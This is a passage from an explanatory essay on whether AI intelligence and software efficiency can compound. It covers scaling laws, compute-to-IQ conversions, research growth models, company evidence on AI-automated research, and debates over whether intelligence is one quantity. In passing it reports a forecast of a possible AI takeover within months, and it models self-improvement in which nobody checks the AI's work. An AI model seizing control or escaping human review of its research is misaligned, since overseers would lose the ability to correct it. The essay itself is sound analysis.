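The figure of a million depends on leaving out the floor, the part of the loss that no model could remove. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the floor is 1.82 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, so no amount of computation could halve the total. Halving the remaining 0.15 would take about 50 times the computation. Ord observes that Chinchilla's curve bends away from a pure power law and takes this as a sign of even worse scaling, but the floor would also produce a bend of this kind, and it is not a fault in the model. Still, 50 times is a large increase in computation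 for halving the removable error, so his main point holds.

A more important reply is that costs fall. Suppose each level of intelligence costs ten times as much as the one below it, and Altman is right that the price of a given level falls tenfold a year. A customer with a fixed budget could then move up one level every year.

The effect is smaller for developers. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimates that training computation grows fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three, so effective compute grows 12-fold. A developer whose computation stayed constant would gain only the factor of three, or about 0.48 orders of magnitude a year instead of 1.08, a little under half the recent pace. This estimate assumes that researchers could keep finding better algorithms without running larger experiments.

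Ord accepts that progress over time has been impressive, even though progress per unit of resources has not. He also grants that companies may be right to pay for those resources, because slow improvements in quality could still bring in money quickly. Altman's third observation describes this possibility.

### How value could compound

If intelligence rises in equal steps as resources multiply, the value of AI can still multiply if each step is worth more than the last, but it may not multiply fast enough to justify the spending. In this made-up example, each step of intelligence takes ten times the resources, and cost and value both start at 1.

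| Step of intelligence | Cost | Value if every step triples it | Value if the multiplier itself triples (2, 6, 18, 54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 100 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 27 | 216 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 81 | 11,664 |

In the third column, value compounds but falls further behind cost. It would keep up only if each step multiplied it by at least ten, or by somewhat less if chips and algorithms become cheaper in the meantime. In the last column, value grows super-exponentially and overtakes cost at the fourth step. Altman's argument for ever-larger investment therefore depends on either super-exponential growth or a large constant multiplier, and in both cases the value of AI compounds rather than its intelligence.

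Altman offers no data for the claim, and it would be hard to test. An economist would first need a scale of intelligence with equal steps, chosen without looking at value, because otherwise they could stretch or squeeze the scale until any set of values looked super-exponential. They would then need to estimate what models at four or more levels were worth to their users. Three levels give only two multipliers from one level's value to the next, which is hardly enough to tell a rising trend from chance. They would also need to separate the effect of better models from that of more customers, since a product that never improves can create more value every year by gaining customers.

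The best evidence so far is indirect. Redwood Research notes that the best research scientists at an AI company appear to be far more productive than the median one, which suggests that value rises steeply near the top of the human range. But it also warns that returns might diminish sharply just beyond that range, and that in some fields they may diminish steeply anyway. Companies' willingness to spend is even weaker evidence, because it shows what investors hope for. If Altman's second observation is right, a developer also has little time to recover its costs before the same level of AI sells for a tenth of the price. Customers might then receive most of the value, which would not fund the next model.

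### Converting the logarithm into IQ points

Some proponents of the logarithmic view put a number on each step by matching two S-shaped curves. The first describes AI models. On a typical benchmark, their success rate climbs from 10 to 90 per cent in about a year, during which effective compute grows about tenfold. The climb therefore takes about one order of magnitude, with a range from a half to two. In log-odds, the distance between 10 and 90 per cent is about 4.4, so the chance of success at a task is

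p = σ(4.4 × (log₁₀C − log₁₀C₅₀))

where σ is the logistic function, C is effective compute and C₅₀ is the amount that gives an even chance.

The second curve, from item response theory, describes a person's chance of answering a particular IQ question correctly. It is also logistic, and it climbs from 10 to 90 per cent over about 50 IQ points, with a range from 25 to 70 or more. If the two climbs are equivalent, an order of magnitude of effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points. The proponents treat this as a rough estimate and consider anything from 25 to 100 plausible. At 50 points per order of magnitude, the 900-point gain from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would need 900 / 50 = 18 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

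Redwood Research estimated a lower rate by comparing the exam scores of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4, which had perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute, did about one standard deviation better on exams for which the spread of human scores is known. The gains ranged from 0.5 on the SAT (a college admission test) to 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE (a graduate school admission test). Redwood's estimate is about 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude, "with huge error bars", and assumes that developers would use part of the added compute to run more and faster copies. If we treat these as standard deviations of IQ, the rate is 18 IQ points per order of magnitude. An estimate from the link between brain size and IQ gives two to six standard deviations, or 30 to 90 points.

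| IQ points per order of magnitude | Orders of magnitude from IQ 100 to 300 | Orders of magnitude from IQ 100 to 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 11 | 50 |
| 25 | 8 | 36 |
| 50 | 4 | 18 |
| 100 | 2 | 9 |

If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, each order of magnitude in the table takes one year. The proponents suppose that better processors might provide about five more orders of magnitude and better algorithms another five. Those ten would be enough for IQ 1000 if each added 100 points, but they would fall eight short at 50 points each and 26 short at 25. The conclusion that IQ 1000 is out of reach for decades therefore holds at 50 and 25 points but not at 100. Data would be another obstacle, because under Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe the amount of training data grows with the square root of computation. Increasing computation by 18 orders of magnitude would require a billion times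 as much data.

Intelligence that grows in equal steps can still grow quickly. At 50 points a year, an AI system would gain 100 points in two years, which is about the gap between a person with a serious intellectual disability and one of the cleverest people in a large city.

### Objections to the conversion

Critics object that the curves for AI reflect the choices of test designers. Designers rarely publish benchmarks that models have already mastered, and they mix easy and hard problems to make their benchmarks last, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. If effective compute grew 100-fold a year but designers still made benchmarks that lasted a year, the same method would find that the climb took two orders of magnitude of compute, each worth 25 IQ points instead of 50. The estimated gain per order of magnitude therefore depends partly on how long designers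 want their benchmarks to last.

The comparison also sets a whole benchmark against a single IQ question. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems has a wider curve than any one of its problems, so correcting for this mismatch would raise the rate above 50.

Defenders reply that the logarithm of compute is the natural scale, because the curves are symmetrical when plotted against it and lopsided when plotted against compute itself. The logarithm is convenient, but if log-odds rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the odds themselves multiply. A climb from 10 to 90 per cent over a tenfold increase in compute takes the odds from 1/9 to 9, so every tenfold increase multiplies the odds of success at a given task by 81. A researcher who measured intelligence by those odds would say that it compounds faster than compute does. The same doubt applies to the nearly straight rise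 of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many such curves.

The human half of the conversion is weaker. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) points out that the number of neurons varies less than twofold between people. At 50 points per order of magnitude, a twofold difference in computation would account for 15 IQ points. People within three standard deviations of the average span 90 points, which would require a 63-fold difference in computation at the same rate. Proponents suggest that people may differ in how efficiently they learn, or that only a small part of the brain does abstract reasoning and this part varies more than the whole. Either could be true, but if IQ differences between people come mostly from something other than computation, there is little reason to expect 50 points on the human scale to match a tenfold increase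 in a machine's computation.

Researchers could test this directly by writing new IQ questions, giving them to people and to a range of models, and measuring how much effective compute it takes for models to get from 10 to 90 per cent success on each question. The proponents recommend this experiment but could not find anyone who had done it properly. Models' total scores on unpublished IQ questions have risen by only 15 to 20 points a year, close to Redwood Research's rate. However, uneven abilities could make total scores rise more slowly than success on any single question.

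## The view that AI research done by AI will make growth compound

On the logarithmic view, each step of intelligence takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, and people supply the increase by buying more chips and inventing better algorithms. Others expect AI systems to take over inventing the algorithms. A system that found a more efficient algorithm could then run more copies of itself on the same chips, and those copies might find the next improvement sooner, even if nobody added chips or staff. Whether progress would speed up or slow down depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

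### How the argument developed

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that an explosion may not follow. If the easy improvements come first, each machine could design a better successor but take longer to do it than its predecessor did. Good assumed that the returns to research would stay high enough to avoid this slowdown, but he didn't say how high they would need to be.

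In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers made the assumption an explicit premise, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, 25 generations multiply intelligence about elevenfold. If the generations are equally long, this is compound growth in the strict sense. Chalmers thought that the gains might be larger, because small differences in people's ability seem to make large differences to what they invent, but he accepted that returns could diminish. He also saw that "10 per cent more intelligent" presupposes a scale. He answered that the argument works for any capacity that helps a system create successors with more of the same capacity, whether or not we call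 it intelligence.

The central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, is how much further ability a system gains when it uses the ability it already has to improve itself. Yudkowsky drew on human evolution since our common ancestor with chimpanzees, on chess programs and on economic growth, and argued that these returns do not diminish steeply. According to Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he thought the resulting explosion could last anywhere from seconds to years. We can infer little about the size of the returns from evidence that leaves so wide a range open.

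### The growth model

Recent work adapts economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research. The adapted model starts from software efficiency, A, which doubles when new methods reach the same performance with half the training computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that A grew 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, measured by the training computation needed to match GPT-2's performance. A is on a ratio scale, so "doubling" has a clear meaning in the model without any scale of intelligence.

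The growth rate of A, meaning the proportion by which it rises in a year, is

g = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller, perhaps because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how fast improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the pace a given effort can achieve.

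While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire them and buy computation for their experiments. If AI does the research, R can rise in proportion to A, because a developer whose software needs half the computation can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The formula becomes

g = k · A^λ · A^(−β) = k · A^(λ−β)

Growth now speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, called the return to research, so growth speeds up only if r is above 1. This table is based on the assumptions that β = 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

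| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| First 10 doublings together | 70 months | 120 months | 242 months |
| First 20 doublings together | 87 months | 240 months | 1,210 months |
| All doublings, however many | 93 months | no limit | no limit |

In the left-hand column, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years, so the formula must break down before then, as the hyperbolic curve must. In the right-hand column, efficiency never stops rising, but each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last. Only the middle column shows compounding in the strict sense, which requires λ and β to be exactly equal. People who expect an intelligence explosion are therefore predicting growth faster than compounding.

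### If intelligence is the logarithm of efficiency

Suppose that intelligence rises by one unit with every doubling of A, as the logarithmic view implies. With λ at 1.2, the first ten units take 70 months and the next ten take 17, so intelligence rises faster and faster. With λ at 1, it rises at a constant rate. With λ at 0.8, it slows down, and the first ten units take 20 years while the next ten take about 80. Someone can therefore accept logarithmic returns and still expect an explosion if they think λ is above 1.

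The explosion would look less dramatic measured in intelligence than in efficiency. Ten doublings of efficiency are about three orders of magnitude. By the conversion rates in the previous section, they would be worth 150 IQ points at 50 points per order of magnitude, or 54 at Redwood Research's rate of 18.

The logarithm would weaken the argument more if it applied to research effort. R rises in proportion to A because greater efficiency lets a developer run more copies. If the developer instead kept the number of AI researchers fixed and used the efficiency only to make them more intelligent, and if their output rose only in proportion to their intelligence, R would grow with the logarithm of A. Growth would then soon slow for any β above zero, because the logarithm of A grows more slowly than any positive power of A. A developer can avoid this by running more copies, and a more intelligent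 researcher may be worth many ordinary ones. Including gains in intelligence in the model therefore requires an estimate of how many extra copies they are worth.

### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers can estimate r from the period when people did the research. If research effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at r times that rate. So if A doubles 1.4 times whenever research effort doubles, r is 1.4. Epoch AI estimated r at about 1.4 for computer vision, using roughly ten years of data. In a study published with the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden adjusted this figure for a future in which AI does all the research and the supply of computation stays constant.

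| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training makes models more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after their main training | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware on which to find new methods | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

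They put the range for r at 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of the median to three times the median. Their probability of about 60 per cent that progress would accelerate follows largely from that choice of range, since about 58 per cent of it lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale. The median is no more certain, because it depends on several large corrections that partly cancel out. One of these doubles r from 1.4 to 2.8, based on an estimate of how many copies a gain in intelligence is worth. That estimate draws on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without the doubling, the other corrections would give an r of about 0.6, and growth would slow down.

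Davidson and Houlden then simulated what would happen after a company replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would raise research labour 900-fold. Their median assumptions are that progress rises only with the square root of labour if computation is fixed, and that parallel workers partly duplicate each other's efforts. The 30-fold gain in speed then makes progress 5.5 times as fast, and the 30-fold gain in numbers multiplies that by 2.8, making progress about 15 times as fast. In surveys, a few AI researchers gave estimates of 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of 8, because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest gains.

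They expect software efficiency to reach a limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point, and they assume that r falls evenly to zero along the way. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. At their median values, each doubling would at first take about 97 per cent as long as the last. This acceleration is much gentler than in the table above, where the exponents are larger. Using their formula, I calculate that progress would speed up by only about 15 per cent in total before it begins to slow.

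In the median case, most of the extra speed therefore comes from the initial jump in research labour, and little from AI improving itself further.

Overall, Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20 per cent that they would compress more than ten. For both estimates, they assume that AI can already do all the research and that nobody pauses to check its work. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

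### Ideas that become harder to find

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, cites this finding as a reason to doubt that the power of intelligence will keep climbing.

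Ideas can become harder to find without stopping an explosion. The finding shows that β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Chip density doubled roughly every two years for some four decades, or about 20 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with nearly five doublings of density, which puts r close to 5, far above 1, even though chip research became much harder. Davidson and Houlden note that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, so chips may be an unusually favourable case.

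Diminishing returns are central to the philosopher David Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving AI will gain intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this growth would have to continue through a long series of improvements, so defenders of the hypothesis need strong evidence that nothing will interrupt it. He also cites bottlenecks, physical limits on computing, and fields in which performance rose roughly linearly while computation grew exponentially.

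The last point is not enough on its own, because logarithmic returns are compatible with accelerating efficiency. The demand for evidence is harder to answer, since a single estimate of r above 1 describes the return at one time, while an explosion needs r to stay above 1 across many doublings. Davidson and Houlden accept much of this in their model, where r falls throughout and the acceleration ends. Thorstad could be right about the singularity hypothesis even if Davidson and Houlden are right about three years of progress happening in one.

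### Limited computation for experiments

AI researchers need time to think of ideas and computers to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computation for the final training of released models and the rest for experiments and other work. If AI multiplied the number of researchers without adding chips, the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

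A shortage of computation would slow AI research less if extra thinking could make up for fewer experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that it partly can, so 100 times the labour with the same computation yields ten times the research effort. If every idea needed a fixed amount of computation to test, extra labour would not help once the computers were fully used, and growth would stop accelerating whatever the value of λ. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well labour can replace computation was inconclusive.

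Some evidence supports the optimistic view. AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought that they would progress only 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computation. AI systems doing the research could also choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and make fewer mistakes. But people who have never worked with so little computation may misjudge how much it would slow them down, and small experiments help only if their results also hold for large models.

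That condition may fail. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent work shows that algorithmic progress has brought much larger gains to large training runs than to small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training computation and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two quantities. Better algorithms help until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become, and it rises again only when the developer adds computation. If real algorithms behave at all like this, past efficiency gains overstate what AI could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

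Uneven progress could also produce a spurt instead of an explosion. Suppose training involves two processes and AI can improve only one. Once that process uses almost no resources, improving it further hardly reduces the total. Some gains are also tightly limited. For example, a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

### Whether the loop now sustains itself

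Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could already keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in staff or computation. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1: the return to research, the increase in research effort from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen by about 6.5 points whenever training computation grew by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 15 points for a tenfold increase. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation. The loop then sustains itself if research effort also grows by a factor of e over those 6.5 points, or about 15 per cent per point.

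The result does not depend on the units of the index. If Epoch AI doubled every score, a tenfold increase in computation would bring 30 points instead of 15, and the threshold would fall to about 7.5 per cent per point. But any measured gain in research would also be spread over twice as many points, so the comparison would not change.

The paper estimates the actual gain by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point, well below 15 per cent. According to the paper, fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and the gain for engineers is larger than the gain in research as a whole, which also depends on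 computation.

Naam is more sceptical, estimating that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' numbers. Much of the difference could come from the productivity estimate. In METR's survey, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points. With those gains, the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

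The conclusion also depends on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate that, counting every kind of improvement, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent per point, so a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current gain.

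### Evidence from AI companies

Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only general direction from people, up from 1 per cent in March, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). But as of September, the company had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

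The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the original work instantly, the other 74 per cent would take as long as before, so the work as a whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace, and 90 per cent to make it ten times as fast. A moderate acceleration now therefore would not rule out a much larger one near full automation. The calculation leaves out research that people would never have attempted, which could make the effect larger.

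Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that AI is already speeding up the company's work, but that full self-improvement has not been reached and is not inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues cite its figures that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time. Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, objects that the company has shown only faster coding under human control, and that further progress needs new ideas. Lines of code are a poor measure of research. The result on research decisions is more relevant, though choosing well between options is easier than thinking of them.

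Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Newer evidence points to a stronger effect. METR examined unpublished data at Anthropic and concluded that growth in training computation did not cause the company's progress to accelerate in late 2025. Noahpinion reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. If so, Naam's observation in September that there was no sign of acceleration no longer holds, at least for that company. However, METR measured progress on Anthropic's internal index, and outsiders cannot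 check the data.

Even an acceleration caused mostly by AI would not show that r is above 1. Adding AI to a company's research speeds up progress whatever the value of r, just as hiring thousands of people would. But once the company stops adding resources, the pace keeps rising if r is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. AI companies are nowhere near that point. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot keep growing at that rate, so some of the recent acceleration may come from a one-time shift.

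Forecasts have changed faster than the evidence on r. According to the thezvi blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted after METR's report that very rapid progress would come very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. The blog's author puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the date. In the growth model, for example, if β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, lowering λ from 1.2 to 1.1 moves the date at which efficiency would become infinite from 93 months away to 179.

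## The view that intelligence is not a single quantity

The growth model in the previous section works without a scale of intelligence. Anyone who says that AI is getting several times smarter does need one, and so does Altman when he says that intelligence rises in equal steps. Critics who deny that such a scale exists make three claims, which are easy to run together:

- Intelligence consists of many abilities, and a mind can be strong in some and weak in others.
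- Intelligence is relative to an environment or a purpose, so a mind that does well in one setting may be helpless in another.
- Intelligence is not the kind of thing that comes in amounts.

Someone can accept one of these claims without the others. A decathlon has ten events, for example, but each result is a time or a distance, and both are quantities.

### Many abilities

In his WIRED essay *The AI Cargo Cult: The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that there is no ladder of intelligence, just as there is none of evolution. Every living species has been evolving for equally long, so bacteria are not on a lower rung than people. No one can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence either. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person can do. Kelly concludes that the phrase "smarter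 than humans" is meaningless. He expects engineers to build many new kinds of mind, each better than ours at something but none better at everything.

That forecast also depends on the claim that no design can be the best at every task, because engineers always face trade-offs. This is true of designs that use the same resources, but a new laptop is faster and lighter than one from 1990 and stores more. A system with enough computation might likewise beat people at every task despite its trade-offs. Kelly also points out that machines as a class surpass people physically, although no single machine does. That offers limited reassurance, because a company can use many different machines and give each task to the best one.

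In 2017 Kelly found that the inputs to AI were growing exponentially, but he found no evidence that its intelligence was, on any measure. When he asked Ray Kurzweil, a well-known forecaster of exponential progress, for evidence, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so the levels rise linearly. This is close to the logarithmic view that Altman proposed eight years later. Kelly's "any measure" is now out of date, since the length of the tasks that AI can complete has been doubling regularly, though task length may not be a measure of intelligence.

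In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to the idea that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. People described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey gets measurably higher, but climbing better will never get it to the moon. Mitchell thinks the missing ingredient in AI is common sense.

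Of her examples, Deep Blue led to little outside chess, while GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, could do a much wider range of things. Some successes are first steps, though it is a mistake to assume that all of them are. Mitchell's warning about names has held up better. Models beat people on benchmarks with "reading comprehension" in their names, which led to headlines that computers could read better than humans, but the tests covered only a limited form of reading and often allowed shortcuts. Researchers who agree that there are many abilities may still be wrong about which one a test measures.

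The philosopher Susan Schneider calls AI systems "savants" if they far exceed people at some tasks and fall far below them at others. She includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, and warns that we may be caught off guard if we expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop her argument but prefer the word "strange", partly because many autistic people object to the label "savant". They use "strange" only to mean that the pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike ours. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject critics' claim that such errors prove the program understands nothing. Likewise, they argue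 that a machine's high score on an IQ test is not evidence of broad ability.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to a single scale because someone has to choose how to weight different types of task. One researcher might divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type matters, and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Another could make equally reasonable choices and get a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless we can at least rank minds in a single order. A ranking is necessary but not enough, because a growth rate needs a ratio scale.

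### Intelligence relative to an environment

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is unfair to judge a dolphin or a computer only by the tasks people care about, just as it would be unfair to judge people by how well they do in the deep sea or navigate by echolocation. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls this outlook pluralism and contrasts it with realism, the view that intelligence is one universal capacity that different systems have to different degrees.

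Pluralists give the example of the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. The method works well on featureless ground but would fail in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that the shared problem exists only in the observer's description. It is hard to think of an experiment that would settle this. Realists can read the scaling laws as evidence that models are converging on general intelligence, while pluralists can read them as improvement on particular benchmarks.

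Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has a drawback. If every strategy that works in its own environment counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. It is more useful to name the environment. For example, "AI is getting better at repairing software" is a claim relative to one environment, but anyone can test it.

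In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet relates intelligence to a range of tasks too, but he measures learning instead of performance. A program can be very skilled because its developers built their own knowledge into it, or because it has practised an enormous amount. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking account of what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. The tasks should be new to both the system and its developers. He distinguishes several degrees of generalisation:

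| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide field | Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new kinds of task | So far only people and perhaps other animals, he wrote in 2019 |

Chollet is often listed among the critics of simple scales, but he still defines intelligence as a quantity, the efficiency with which a system learns skills. If one system needs 1,000 examples to reach a certain level of skill and another needs 500, the second is twice as efficient at learning that skill. If the number needed halved every year, learning efficiency would compound, just as software efficiency can. But a model that improves only because its developers trained it on more data has gained skill without becoming more intelligent in Chollet's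 sense. Much of the growth in inputs that Aschenbrenner counts would therefore not be growth in intelligence by this definition.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks use puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorising answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that these benchmarks may measure only skill at one class of puzzle. If so, even a sharp rise in scores, such as that of OpenAI's o3 on the original ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024, could come from a narrow improvement.

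### A single number for all environments

The most ambitious attempt to define intelligence as a single number is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. After reviewing dozens of definitions, they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They accept that performance depends on the environment, and try to remove this dependence by averaging performance over every environment a computer could simulate.

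In their set-up, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. The total reward from any environment is at most 1. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and Σ means adding up over all environments. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns rewards only in chess, while a basic learning program that picks up simple patterns in many environments scores higher.

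Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. Occam's razor may be a good guide to what comes next in a sequence, but it is not a guide to which tasks matter. Driving through a city takes a long program to describe, so it has almost no weight in Legg and Hutter's measure, however much we care about it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, though it supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments.

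No program can calculate K exactly for every environment, so researchers can only approximate the score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes one attempt. A deeper difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the language, or "reference machine", could change which of two agents ranks higher, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

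Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of language can change an agent's score. Suppose an environment gives an agent the maximum reward for ever if it first goes left, and nothing if it first goes right. We can choose a language in which this environment has a weight of 0.999 and all the others share 0.001. Every agent that starts by going left then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts by going right scores below 0.001. A program that can only go left beats one that could learn almost anything but happens to try right first. The change in weights is fairly small, since multiplying a weight by 0.001 is like making the environment's program about ten bits longer.

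More generally, Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some choice of language puts it almost at the top. Such languages are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" language that would exclude them. We could require that programs in it be easy to translate into some standard language, but then we would have to choose the standard.

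Even with an agreed language, intelligence on this measure could not compound for long. The score is always below 1, so an agent that scored 0.6 could never double its intelligence. Using less computation to do the same things would not raise the score either, because Legg and Hutter leave computing resources out of the definition. They argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

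### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

The essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, in Notes from the Circus, makes the most radical objection. It relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it are composed of smaller ones. Length meets this condition, because two metres consist of one metre and another metre, but nationality does not. Michell complained that psychologists started scoring people's intelligence without first finding out whether intelligence has this structure.

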